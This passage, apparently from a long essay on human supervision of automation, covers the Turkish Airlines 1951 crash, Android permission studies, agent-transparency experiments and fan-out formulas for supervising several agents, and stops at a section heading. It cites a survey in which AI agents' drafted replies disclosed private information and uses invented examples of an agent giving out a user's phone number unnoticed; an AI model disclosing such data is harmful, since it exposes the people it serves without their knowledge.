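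The autothrottle took its height from the faulty left altimeter, so it went into a mode meant for the last 27 feet before touchdown and reduced the engines to minimum thrust. The autopilot was using the right altimeter, which was correct, and kept following the path to the runway. As the plane lost speed, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on that path. Each system responded correctly to its own data, but together they were bringing the plane towards a stall, where the wings no longer provide enough lift.

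| Point in the approach | What the pilots could see or feel |
|---|---|
| Before the loss of thrust | −8 feet on the captain's display and the correct height on the first officer's |
| When the autothrottle changed mode | The word "RETARD" on both displays |
| At 750 feet | Speed falling below the selected 144 knots |
| At 126 knots | The frame of the speed indicator changing colour and flashing |
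| At 460 feet | The control column shaking to warn of a stall |

To work out the problem from the first two signs, the pilots would have had to know that the autothrottle used the left altimeter even though the first officer was flying with the right-hand autopilot. They would also have had to realise that the system accepted −8 feet as a valid height, and that "RETARD" meant the engines would stay at minimum thrust while the autopilot kept flying the approach. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the crew could not have known that the autothrottle was using the wrong height. Their in-flight manuals had no procedure for a faulty radio altimeter, and their training hadn't covered the system in enough detail.

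Boeing had some of this information by 2004, when it added a warning to a guide that maintenance crews and pilots consult before a flight. If a radio altimeter wasn't working, they were not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for the approach and landing. After the accident, the Board asked whether the same rule should apply to faults that appear in flight. Boeing replied that a checklist has to start from a failure the crew can readily identify, and that this one gave no alert. It added that the fault was too complex for one checklist to cover every situation, and that such a rule would needlessly remove the benefit of a backup. The first objection is a good one, but in making it Boeing in effect admitted that the crew were supervising something they couldn't diagnose. The Board accepted that a checklist might be the wrong place for the information, but still thought Boeing should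 have told pilots about it in 2004.

The pilots could still have saved the plane without a diagnosis if they had noticed that it was getting too slow. Their speed was on the display in front of them. They probably missed it partly because they were still going through the landing checklist. In such poor visibility, the airline's rules required them to break off the landing if they hadn't finished the checklist by 1,000 feet, but they continued. Flight Safety Foundation notes that air traffic control had also brought the plane in high and close to the runway. A plane in that position has to lose height and speed, so low thrust would probably have looked normal at first.

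When the control column began to shake, the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain then took over the controls, which seems to have interrupted the first officer, and the autothrottle, still on, pulled the levers back. Sarter and Woods had found a very similar problem in the abandoned takeoff, though there the autothrottle would have moved the levers forward. Nobody pushed the levers fully forward again until nine seconds after the shaking began. By then, the plane had stalled at about 350 feet, too low to recover.

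The accident fits poorly with Norman's thought experiment, because none of the three pilots in the cockpit, including one who was there to observe the flight, recognised the loss of speed until the stall warning. It better supports his broader point. The autothrottle did give feedback, but only a single word that named its mode without explaining what was wrong. A message that the engines were at minimum thrust because the left altimeter read −8 feet would have left the crew much less to work out.

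Investigators write reports like these only after a disaster, so the reports can show how a hidden data source misled one crew, but not how many other crews had the same fault and noticed it in time. AVweb says this plane's altimeter had caused problems on earlier flights. Those flights landed safely, so the fault didn't inevitably lead to a crash.

### Personal data on phones

When a system sends out data without displaying it, the supervisor may get no warning beforehand and see no outcome to learn from afterwards. For example, a buyer may never learn that her automated agent has given out her phone number, whereas a ship's crew will eventually discover that they are off course when they reach a shoal.

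Smartphones created this problem long before AI agents. Primal Wijesekera and colleagues measured it in *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), a field study in which 36 people used phones with a modified version of Android for about a week. The phones recorded every time an app asked for something protected by a permission, such as the user's location. There were about 27 million requests, an average of 750,000 per person, or more than one per second. About three-quarters came when the user had no visible sign that the app was running.

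Wijesekera and colleagues also interviewed the participants about requests from their own phones. At least 80% of participants would have liked to block at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third. These answers probably overstate what people would block in practice, because participants could say no in an interview without the risk of breaking an app. But they suggest that the list of permissions Android users then accepted when installing an app told them little about what they were agreeing to.

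Asking the user about each request would not have worked at that rate. Even one question per thousand requests would have meant over 100 questions a day. Most would have been about something harmless, so users would soon have learned to tap "allow" without reading, even for the few that mattered.

The figures from 2015 don't describe a current phone, because permission systems have changed since then. Later in 2015, Android began to ask for sensitive permissions when an app first needed them instead of during installation. Newer versions let people share their location only while they are using an app, or grant a permission once. They also withdraw permissions from apps that haven't been used for months, show an indicator when an app is using the camera or microphone, and list which apps have recently used sensitive permissions.

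Most of these changes let one decision cover many requests, which saves the user a lot of effort, but her decision also covers situations she didn't have in mind. She might share her location with a weather app to get a forecast, and the app could then use it for advertising. A permission controls what data an app can read, but usually not where the app sends it, so she can see that the app used her location at 15:40 and still not know who has it now.

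### When the agent writes the message

Tracking where data comes from and goes is harder with an AI agent, because the agent may need broad access to be useful at all. An agent that answers someone's email has to read it and decide what is appropriate to share with each recipient. One natural safeguard is to let that person read every reply before it is sent.

Zhang, Guo and Li surveyed 300 people for *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024). Participants wrote their own reply to a message and then judged an AI agent's reply to the same message. Many preferred the agent's reply even though it gave away more private information, or thought both replies were good. As a result, the share of harmful disclosures rose from 15.7% with people's own replies to 55.0% with the agent's help.

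The 55% measures how often people let a harmful disclosure through in these particular situations, not how often agents leak private information. Because the situations were part of a survey, participants had less to lose than they would with their own secrets, and they might read more carefully before sending a real message to their boss. Still, the difference is large, and the same people had usually avoided such disclosures when they wrote the reply themselves.

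One explanation is that someone writing a reply has to decide to include each private detail, while a reviewer has to notice an inappropriate detail in a reply that otherwise answers the message well. The reviewer may be judging mainly whether the reply is polite and complete. This resembles the difference between active and passive processing in Endsley and Kiris's experiment, though the survey wasn't designed to test this explanation. People's trust in AI may also have contributed.

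Many people in this survey approved the disclosure even though they could see the whole message. In contrast, the officers of the Royal Majesty had to infer their real position from two abbreviations, and an Android user couldn't see most of what her apps were doing.

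## Does showing more of a system's workings lighten the load or add to it?

If supervisors miss failures because a system hides them, the obvious remedy is to show more. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) sets out two plausible predictions about how this affects workload. Showing more could add to the load because supervisors have to read and make sense of the extra information. It could also lighten the load because supervisors can see what the system is doing instead of having to work it out, and they have less to keep in their heads.

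Both effects can occur at once, in which case the balance depends on how often she would otherwise have had to guess:

change in time = time to read the display − (share of cases in which she would have had to guess × time a guess takes)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the buyer's agent displays a summary of its reasons for each order, which takes her 30 seconds to read. Without it, she would search the log for ten minutes whenever an order puzzled her. If one order in five puzzled her, the summary would save an average of two minutes of searching per order, well over the time spent reading it. If only one in fifty did, it would save 12 seconds, less than the reading time. This calculation leaves out whether the summary improves her decisions, but it suggests that the same display could help someone who has to judge every order and burden someone who only keeps an eye on the agent.

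### What a transparent display contains

Many researchers design their displays around the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues published in 2014. Its three levels are based partly on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The table shows each level on a screen from a simulator, where people followed an agent along a route, and on an invented screen for the buyer.

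| SAT level | What the display shows | Simulator screen | Buyer's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing and what it is trying to achieve | A battery indicator and the number of the next waypoint | "Comparing machines at three shops" |
| 2 | Why it is doing this | A time symbol, meaning that saving time is the priority | "Rejected the cheapest machine: 62 cm wide" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how certain this is | A red box beside a clock for an expected delay, and a light red border for uncertainty | "Delivery on Friday if the shop's stock figure is correct" |

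Endsley's levels describe what a person has grasped, while the SAT levels describe what a designer has displayed, so a buyer can have the third row on her screen and still not anticipate a late delivery.

None of the three levels deals specifically with data flows. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes an earlier model by Lyons (2013) that comes closer. In one example, a robot finds emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. A supervisor who knows this can discount the robot's conclusions if somebody has tampered with the sensors. The pilots of flight 1951 lacked this kind of knowledge about their autothrottle. Of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, eight used the SAT model and only one used Lyons's, so most of the evidence concerns a system's reasons and forecasts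 more than the sources of its data.

Adding more levels of information doesn't always help. Bhaskara reviewed five early studies and found that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but that further information sometimes made it worse. In the only study that measured situation awareness, showing reasoning and predicted outcomes improved it, but the benefit disappeared when the display also included uncertainty. The uncertainty may have confused people, or the screen may have been too full. Experiments of this kind can't easily distinguish the two explanations, because each level adds both a new kind of information and more to read.

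### Seventeen experiments and three jobs

van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 articles for experiments that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. They kept 17, the oldest from 2014, and sorted them by what people had to do. Some participants answered the system's proposals, for instance by choosing between two plans for defending a base with uninhabited vehicles. Others supervised a system and stepped in when necessary, as operators do in a nuclear control room. The rest only monitored, for example by watching a self-driving car without being able or required to intervene.

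| Job | Experiments | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering proposals | 6 | Measured in one, with conflicting results | No change | More accurate decisions in three of four; response times mixed |
| Supervising and stepping in | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower, but higher in one | Mostly better |
| Only monitoring | 6 | Mostly unchanged | Mixed | Measured in one, with no difference |

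The reviewers concluded that transparency looks promising for the first two jobs and does not add to workload. This fits the formula, because someone who has to accept or reject a proposal needs to know the reasons every time, while someone who only watches can't do much with them. But only one of the six monitoring experiments measured performance, so nobody can say with confidence that transparency doesn't help with monitoring.

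A finding of "no change" in workload is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The smallest study had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate increase. The original papers reported their statistics so unevenly that the reviewers had to count results instead of pooling effect sizes. In addition, 12 of the 17 papers used students or other non-experts.

The two reported increases in workload are not very convincing either. In one experiment, people looked longer at the fuller display, perhaps only because there was more to look at. In the other, NASA-TLX scores rose, but mainly on the physical demand scale, and the experimenters thought participants might have counted the extra reading as physical work.

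### Ship navigators

In a later experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 expert navigators to interpret the output of a system that steers a ship clear of other vessels and shallow water. The experiment used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four displays that differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

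The more transparent displays improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic generally made the situation harder to understand, but with more transparency the navigators still understood the system's reasoning well. However, they took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display also showed its reasoning.

The extra information can increase their total effort even if their workload is unchanged, because someone who works equally hard for longer puts in more effort overall. The extra time may not matter when two ships are half an hour apart, but it could if they are about to collide, and the researchers advise caution in urgent situations.

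These displays were also unusually well prepared. According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, the project included observing and interviewing 11 navigators and developing the designs in workshops with five. The experiment therefore shows what a careful designer can achieve. It tested whether navigators understood the system, which is necessary but not sufficient for preventing a collision.

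### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Understanding a system should help people notice when it is wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tests this well because its experiment gave students advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. For each mission, an automated system compared two uninhabited vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, adjusted for conditions such as rain, and recommended one. The student had 25 seconds to accept the advice or choose the other vehicle.

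Each student did 100 missions with a simple display, which showed how much importance the system gave each factor. For the other 100, a fuller display also showed which vehicle the system rated better on each factor, with bar charts of how it had calculated the scores.

With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and rated their workload slightly lower, by no more than 0.2 standard deviations. The gain in speed was clear only among students who did not also see the system's confidence ratings. But the fuller display did not lead students to reject wrong advice more often.

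In an invented example, a student accepts 84% of right advice with the simple display and 92% with the fuller one, and rejects 60% of wrong advice with both. Over 100 missions, 75 of them with right advice, she makes 78 correct decisions with the simple display and 84 with the fuller one. All of the improvement comes from accepting right advice more often. She still follows 10 of the system's 25 mistakes, so the fuller display has not helped her with the job of catching them.

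The fuller display did contain evidence of the mistakes. If the system left out the rain, the chart had no rain symbol, and if it miscalculated the rain's effect, the chart showed the wrong number. To notice either, a student had to compare the chart with the map or the list of conditions. A missing symbol is easy to overlook, like the pilots' missing glideslope indicators. Because the chart came from the same faulty calculation as the advice, a student who only checked whether the recommended vehicle had the better scores would usually find that it did. In much the same way, the officers of the Royal Majesty found their ship on track when they plotted its GPS position on paper.

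In a tenth of the missions where the advice was right, the researchers included errors that didn't affect which vehicle was better. Students therefore had to spot errors and also work out whether they mattered. This took time, and they had only 25 seconds to decide.

Related studies have found the same tendency to agree. In experiments from 2023 and 2024 by members of the same research group, a fuller display made people better at telling right advice from wrong, but also more inclined to accept advice, whether right or wrong. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people who were shown more of the system's workings rejected less of the wrong advice and were worse at telling it from right advice.

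How much a fuller display helps seems to depend on how reliable people expect the system to be. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants before each block of missions how reliable the system was. The fuller display helped participants reject wrong advice when they expected low reliability, but they still tended to accept wrong advice when they expected high reliability. Gegoff and colleagues suggested that participants expecting high reliability may not have examined the explanations closely enough. If so, explanations are least useful for catching the rare mistakes of a reliable system.

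### Showing how confident the system is

A confidence rating might solve this by showing people which explanations to check closely. The researchers in the 2024 experiment expected students to benefit more from the fuller display when the system was only "somewhat" confident, but found no evidence that they did. Students became more suspicious of such advice whichever display they saw.

Whether this suspicion helps depends on how often low-confidence advice is wrong. In this experiment, such advice was right about 60% of the time, so a student who rejected all of it would have been right only about 40% of the time. In a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots used a system that gave advice about ice on the aircraft. Its low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot who rejected all of it would have been right 75% of the time. Some pilots reported doing this. Pilots who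 saw the confidence ratings were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only the system's overall reliability.

Seeing a system's confidence may also be more useful to busy people. In Wiczorek and Manzey's 2014 experiments, people did better with an alarm that distinguished "potentially too high" from "too high" than with a simple alarm. Unlike the students choosing vehicles, they had another task to do at the same time, so the distinction may have helped them decide when to break off and check.

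A system can only calculate its confidence from the data it has. On the Royal Majesty, a confidence rating based on how closely the autopilot and the GPS receiver agreed would have stayed high while the ship drifted off course.

### A contrary report from the US Army

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* that transparency increases workload. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, 24 army aviators did four cockpit-like tasks at once: keeping a moving circle on a target, managing fuel, responding to warning lights and following radio instructions. When a computer model estimated that their workload was too high, the automation either took over a task or suggested doing so. In two of the four ten-minute sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation acted. In the other two, the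 aviators had only the switches.

Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding such a panel during demanding phases of flight, but their averages do not support their conclusion about workload. The table combines sessions in which the automation took over by itself with sessions in which it made suggestions.

| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall NASA-TLX rating | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |
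| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes, better with the panel |
| Score for responding to warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes, better with the panel |
| Awareness: comprehension | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes, worse with the panel |
| Awareness: projection | 0.29 | 0.63 | Yes, better with the panel |

Only two of the individual workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, differed reliably between the displays. The report gives both as negative numbers so that, according to its scoring note, a higher value means more workload. The table here reverses the signs, and its figures show the aviators coping better with the panel. Vogl and colleagues interpret both measures, and projection, the opposite way, so either the scoring note or their interpretation must be wrong.

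The mix-up may have come from combining ten workload measures with principal components analysis. The sign of the scores this technique produces is arbitrary, so a high score can mean either high or low workload until someone checks which. Whatever the cause, the report is poor evidence that transparency increases workload. The loss of comprehension is consistent with the report's text and may be a real drawback. Comprehension fell more when the automation took over without approval (from 0.70 to 0.57) than when it made suggestions (from 0.85 to 0.82).

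### Two meta-analyses

Meta-analyses, like single experiments, reach different conclusions about the benefits of transparency. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) were more favourable in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists their work among the reviews that link transparency to more accurate use of automation, without increases in decision time or workload.

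The two may disagree less than they seem to. Failing to find an average benefit doesn't show that there is none, especially when results vary a lot. Suppose that transparency improves performance by 0.6 standard deviations in five experiments and worsens it by 0.1 in five others. The average is an improvement of 0.25, but with only ten results that vary this much, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.51. Because the interval includes zero, a researcher couldn't conclude that transparency helps on average, even though it helped in half of the experiments. A designer would learn more from what those five experiments had in common than from the average.

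### Why the results differ

Where the information appears seems to matter a great deal. Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear operators, which van de Merwe and colleagues included in their review. In the first two, information about the automation appeared mainly beside the pumps, valves and other components it controlled, and the operators reported a lower workload, responded faster and detected more problems. In the third, an automated agent ran the whole plant, and separate displays showed what it was doing. Workload and awareness did not change, and the operators detected fewer plant problems with the displays than without them.

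The reviewers suggested that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant and that operators struggled to monitor both the plant and the agent. The third experiment also used a different kind of automation, so the placement of the displays may not fully explain the results. Still, the mixed evidence is hard to blame on inexperienced students, since experts experienced both the benefits and the drawbacks.

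Some information also isn't worth displaying because people can easily guess it. In one experiment in the review, a robot reported that it had detected an obstacle and would turn. Adding that it was turning "in order to avoid a collision" did not improve people's situation awareness.

The students choosing vehicles decided faster with the fuller display, while the navigators took longer. This is probably because the students had to compare the vehicles themselves, and the charts removed much of that work. The navigators only had to understand the system's decision, so its reasoning was extra material. Under time pressure, a display that helps with comparison could lighten the load, but one that explains the system's reasoning could add to it.

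Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. One experiment measured situation awareness with SAGAT and with a questionnaire in which people rated their own awareness. Transparency improved the SAGAT scores but not the ratings. "Performance" is an even looser term, since it can mean speed, finding targets or making correct decisions. The vehicle experiment shows that the share of correct decisions can rise even when people catch no more of the system's mistakes.

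### Has anyone shown a "free lunch"?

Automating less would soften the lumberjack effect by reducing the harm from a failure, but it would also reduce the benefit while the system works. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) hoped transparency could be a "free lunch" that reduces the harm and keeps the benefit.

His main evidence comes from two air traffic control experiments by Fitri Trapsilyawati and colleagues, with 48 participants in total, all of whom had worked or trained in air traffic control. An automated aid recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of good advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would put one plane in conflict with another. Half the participants had a side view of the aircraft's altitudes in addition to the usual radar view from above. The side view improved their performance slightly while the aid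 worked, and greatly reduced the drop in performance when the aid first failed. It also improved their situation awareness.

This is closer to real supervision than the vehicle experiment, because the failure surprised participants after a run of good advice. But each participant can have only one first failure, so with about 24 people in each group, a success rate has a margin of error of up to 20 percentage points. Wickens also pointed out that nobody had tested how the side view affects failures at a lower degree of automation, so the full experiment "remains to be done."

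Unlike most transparent displays, the side view showed the altitudes themselves, so participants could see the second conflict without knowing anything about how the aid worked. Wickens reasonably counts a clear view of the raw data as transparency, but such a view might help controllers just as much if they had no aid. It may also be better for catching mistakes than a view of the system's reasoning, because flaws in the reasoning don't distort the raw data. That would explain why the side view helped when the advice was wrong and the students' bar charts did not, though the two tasks are too different to confirm this.

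There is some evidence for Wickens's free lunch, but nobody has yet demonstrated it. In several experiments, people understood more or made better decisions with no measurable increase in workload. Some of them had other drawbacks, though. For example, the navigators took longer, and people in the advice experiments became more ready to agree.

### Letting the supervisor choose the amount of detail

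Vogl and colleagues recommend giving people details on demand. In the example at the start of this section, this would suit a buyer who is puzzled by only one order in fifty. She would read the 30-second summary for that order and skip the other 49. But Vogl and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, since their panel was either present for the whole session or absent.

Details on demand help only if the supervisor has a reason to ask for them. The officers of the Royal Majesty saw their ship on its track, so they would probably never have opened a page about where the position came from.

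Letting users choose when to see details may therefore work better for explanations than for signs of trouble. The buyer's agent could keep its comparison of 200 washing machines behind a button, because the buyer will look for it if the chosen machine seems odd. But if the agent has switched sellers or given out her phone number, it should show her this without being asked, because she may have no reason to look.

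## How many systems can one person supervise?

An agent that reports problems without being asked gives its supervisor time for other work, including supervising more agents. Suppose the landlady is furnishing several flats and assigns one agent to each. The number of agents she can supervise depends on how long she can leave each one alone and how much time she has to spend on it when she returns.

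Computer scientists worked out a way to calculate this for robots. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a robot can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long a person takes to bring it back up to standard. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once:

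fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each of the landlady's agents can run for 12 minutes and then needs her attention for 3, she can deal with four others while the first one runs. Her fan-out is therefore 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5. If the agents' workings are hidden and she needs another 3 minutes to find out what each one has done, each interaction takes 6 minutes and her fan-out drops to 3.

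Olsen and Goodrich call finding this out "context acquisition", and they think it probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. The supervisor also has to choose which robot to help, plan what it should do and turn the plan into commands. Choosing a robot and acquiring context both take longer with more robots, so interaction time isn't really the fixed number that the formula requires.

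### Races with simulated robots

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) tested the idea by having groups of eight people race for cash prizes. Each person had 18 simulated robots and had to find ten targets in a maze. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots that were moving. It was 1.46 for robots that stopped at every obstacle, 2.94 for robots that bounced off obstacles, and 5.11 for robots that planned a route around whatever was nearby.

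In another race, the maze no longer fit on the screen, so people had to scroll. Fan-out for the planning robots was 3.97, although the robots' capabilities had not changed.

A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. When Olsen and Wood cut the speed of the simplest robots to a third, fan-out rose from 0.89 to 2.54, because a slow robot takes longer to run into something. The landlady could also supervise more agents if each one worked more slowly, but her flats might not be ready any sooner.

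Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it stopped making progress. The results were consistently too high because people stepped in earlier than that. They saw dead ends coming, or gave a robot only short errands because they didn't trust it with long ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage by itself from how long the person thinks it can. In that study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle.

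Suppose the landlady's agents can run for 12 minutes but she goes back to each one after 6. With 3-minute interactions, her fan-out is 3 instead of 5. If she thinks they can run for 20 minutes, each agent performs badly for 8 minutes before she returns. An opaque agent makes both mistakes more likely, since she has less to base her estimate on.

### Waiting for attention

The formula also assumes that the supervisor turns to each system the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that systems spend waiting:

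fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible process | 12 min | 3 min | 0 | 5 |
| Hidden process | 12 min | 6 min | 0 | 3 |
| Hidden process, with waiting | 12 min | 6 min | 2 min | 2.5 |

A system may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell studied how much each kind of waiting matters. They had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones that attacked targets on a schedule, and change the plans when something unexpected happened. Three people used each of four versions of the software, which ranged from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

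Systems waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue for the person's attention, and 264 seconds when the person hadn't noticed a problem. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits from the busier of two sessions, their estimate of fan-out, the number of systems one person can supervise, fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. It fell by 36% even for the version that armed and fired by itself.

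One version of the software highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to spread out the work. In the busier session, people became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and long queues built up. The software had given them another task, and the result was much the same as in the flight simulation where people became complacent only when they had other work.

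The experiment is too small to rank the four versions. The long waits also call for some caution, because the software recorded a problem as unnoticed if a drone needed help and the person wasn't doing anything. This may have included people who were thinking about the problem without touching the mouse.

The revised formula is also less exact than it looks. It adds the time a drone spends waiting in a queue to the interaction time, but a waiting drone doesn't use the operator's time, so the addition is a penalty for leaving the drone unattended. The waiting times came from people supervising four drones, who would presumably have kept them waiting less if they had only had two. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction. It is better evidence that four drones were too many for some people than that any particular number would have been right.

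### How busy is too busy?

At the full fan-out of 5, the landlady would be working every minute. Cummings and Mitchell cite three studies in which performance suffered significantly when operators' utilisation, the share of their time spent actively on tasks, exceeded 70%. Each agent with a visible process takes up 3 minutes in every 15, or 20% of her time, so she could supervise three and stay below 70%. An opaque agent takes up 6 minutes in every 18, or a third of her time, so she could supervise two.

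Queues help explain why the limit is so far below 100%. In a standard model from queueing theory, problems arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to solve, and the average wait is:

average wait = average interaction time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

With 3-minute interactions, the average wait is 3 minutes when the supervisor is busy 50% of the time, 7 minutes at 70% and 27 minutes at 90%. The wait rises less steeply for someone supervising only a few systems, because a system that is already waiting can't add another problem to the queue. But she still needs spare time for when several problems arrive together. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, gives evidence from a computer simulation that operators may be more effective when they work below maximum capacity.

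The 70% utilisation figure is a rule of thumb, and being under it doesn't show that a supervisor is coping. The drone operators left problems waiting longest while they appeared to be doing nothing, and their utilisation was low during those minutes.

### What the formula leaves out

To measure a system's neglect time, someone has to recognise when its performance has fallen too low. This is easy with a robot that stops at a wall, but harder with one that moves quickly towards its target while heading into a dead end. Olsen and Goodrich use the second example to show that current performance can be misleading.

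When agents fail silently, the formula can greatly overestimate how many of them one person can supervise. Suppose an agent makes a mistake every 12 minutes that the landlady doesn't notice, such as giving out a tenant's phone number, but stops to ask for help only once an hour. If she measures neglect time from one request to the next, she gets 60 minutes. With 3-minute interactions, she would conclude that she could supervise 21 such agents, although the real number is still at most 5.

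The basic formula also assumes identical systems, so a late response does the same harm whichever one is waiting. If four of the landlady's agents are ordering lamps and the fifth is about to pay for a kitchen, dividing her attention equally is a poor plan. She may have enough time for all five on average and still get to the kitchen purchase too late. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) warns that failing to attend to high-priority tasks in time can be catastrophic in some systems.

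Finally, the formula uses averages, so it is reliable only when problems are spread out over time. Agents that use the same model or the same shop can all go wrong for the same reason. If the shop changes its checkout page and all five agents fail at once, the landlady needs 3 minutes for each, and the last agent waits 12 minutes. Adding the average wait to the formula doesn't solve this, because a low average can include a few very long waits.

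One way around the limit is to command systems in groups. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, concludes from three experiments that group commands are necessary for supervising large numbers of agents, but that they make it harder for operators to see and direct individual agents. For example, a landlady who gives one instruction to 20 agents saves a lot of interaction time, but she is less likely to notice if the agent for one flat misunderstands it.

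### Two agents instead of one

Even a second system can make a noticeable difference. *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), presented at the human factors conference AHFE, reports two small experiments. In the first, 12 undergraduates worked with two types of agent, an assistant that recommended unmanned vehicles for missions and a system that kept a ship on its path. They supervised either one agent at a time or two at once, of the same type or different types. The total number of tasks was the same in every condition.

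| Self-rating | One at a time | Two at once |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 39.8 | 48.3 |
| Situation awareness (higher is better) | 25.0 | 16.6 |
| Out-of-the-loop problems (higher is worse) | 12.7 | 15.9 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Because the number of tasks didn't change, the extra load must have come from how they were arranged, perhaps from dividing attention or switching back and forth. The pace may also have contributed, since two agents working side by side could have finished the same tasks sooner, but Xu and colleagues don't report how long each condition took.

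Mixing the types of agent raised workload slightly, from 42.7 to 45.4. It also reduced situation awareness, but only when people supervised both agents at once. These effects make sense if people need a separate understanding of how each type works. But in the second experiment, with 22 other students, the effect of type on workload was about the same size but not statistically significant, and type had no clear effect on awareness. The evidence that mixed types are harder to supervise is therefore much weaker than the evidence about the number of agents.

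Students in the second experiment also reported a lower workload when the agents showed more of their reasoning, and their accuracy rose from about 75% to 82%.

The drop in awareness in the first experiment may be partly an artefact of the scale on which the students rated their own awareness. That scale is usually scored by subtracting how much attention the situation demanded, so a busier person scores lower even if she understands just as much. Xu and colleagues report no accuracy figures for this experiment, so it shows that supervising two agents felt harder, but not that the students missed more mistakes.

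### The "AI brain fry" survey

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies about similar strain in ordinary jobs for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), published in the management magazine *Harvard Business Review*. According to Werner's *AI Overuse Can Cause Cognitive Fatigue in Workers*, they define AI brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. They distinguish it from burnout, which develops over a longer period and affects emotional and physical wellbeing.

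According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the workers who used AI said they had experienced this kind of fatigue. The figure doesn't measure how often it happened or how long it lasted.

The survey also compared workers whose AI use required more oversight with those whose use required less. Fortune (2026) gives reading and interpreting text from a language model as an example of high oversight, and an agent that completes administrative tasks as an example of low oversight. Workers whose AI use required high oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload.

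In the fan-out formula, these workers have long interaction times because they have to read and judge what each tool produces. Using AI for routine work seems to be different, because workers who did so reported less burnout, though not less mental fatigue.

Workers also reported higher productivity with two tools than with one. Reported productivity peaked at about three tools and declined beyond four. This doesn't establish a fan-out of three, because the number of tools a worker uses can differ from the number of agents at work. One worker might run ten agents in a single tool, while another might use four tools one after the other.

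The percentages are hard to interpret because they compare ratings. If, for example, workers with low oversight had rated their effort at 3 on a five-point scale, 14% more would be about 3.4. That increase might be a real burden, but it doesn't mean that anyone had 14% less capacity left.

The survey was also cross-sectional, meaning it compared different people at one time instead of following the same people as their work changed. Workers with demanding jobs may also have to check AI output most carefully, and they might have been just as tired without it. Fatigue could also make the same amount of oversight feel heavier. Because the same people rated both their oversight and their fatigue, people who tend to give high ratings would make the two look related. BCG's summary of the article says only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion.

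Werner also reports that workers with brain fry made 39% more major errors. If this figure comes from the workers' own answers, as the rest of the survey does, it includes only the errors they noticed and remembered. Compulsive double-checking was one symptom workers described, and it would lead them to find more of their own mistakes. A questionnaire can't measure the errors that nobody notices, which matter most in supervision.

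Several of the researchers work for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on using AI and can profit from a finding that companies need to organise AI work better. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent study, preferably one that assigns people different amounts of oversight and measures their mistakes. Xu and colleagues come closer to that design, but their study had only 12 students.

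### Reading 70,000 messages

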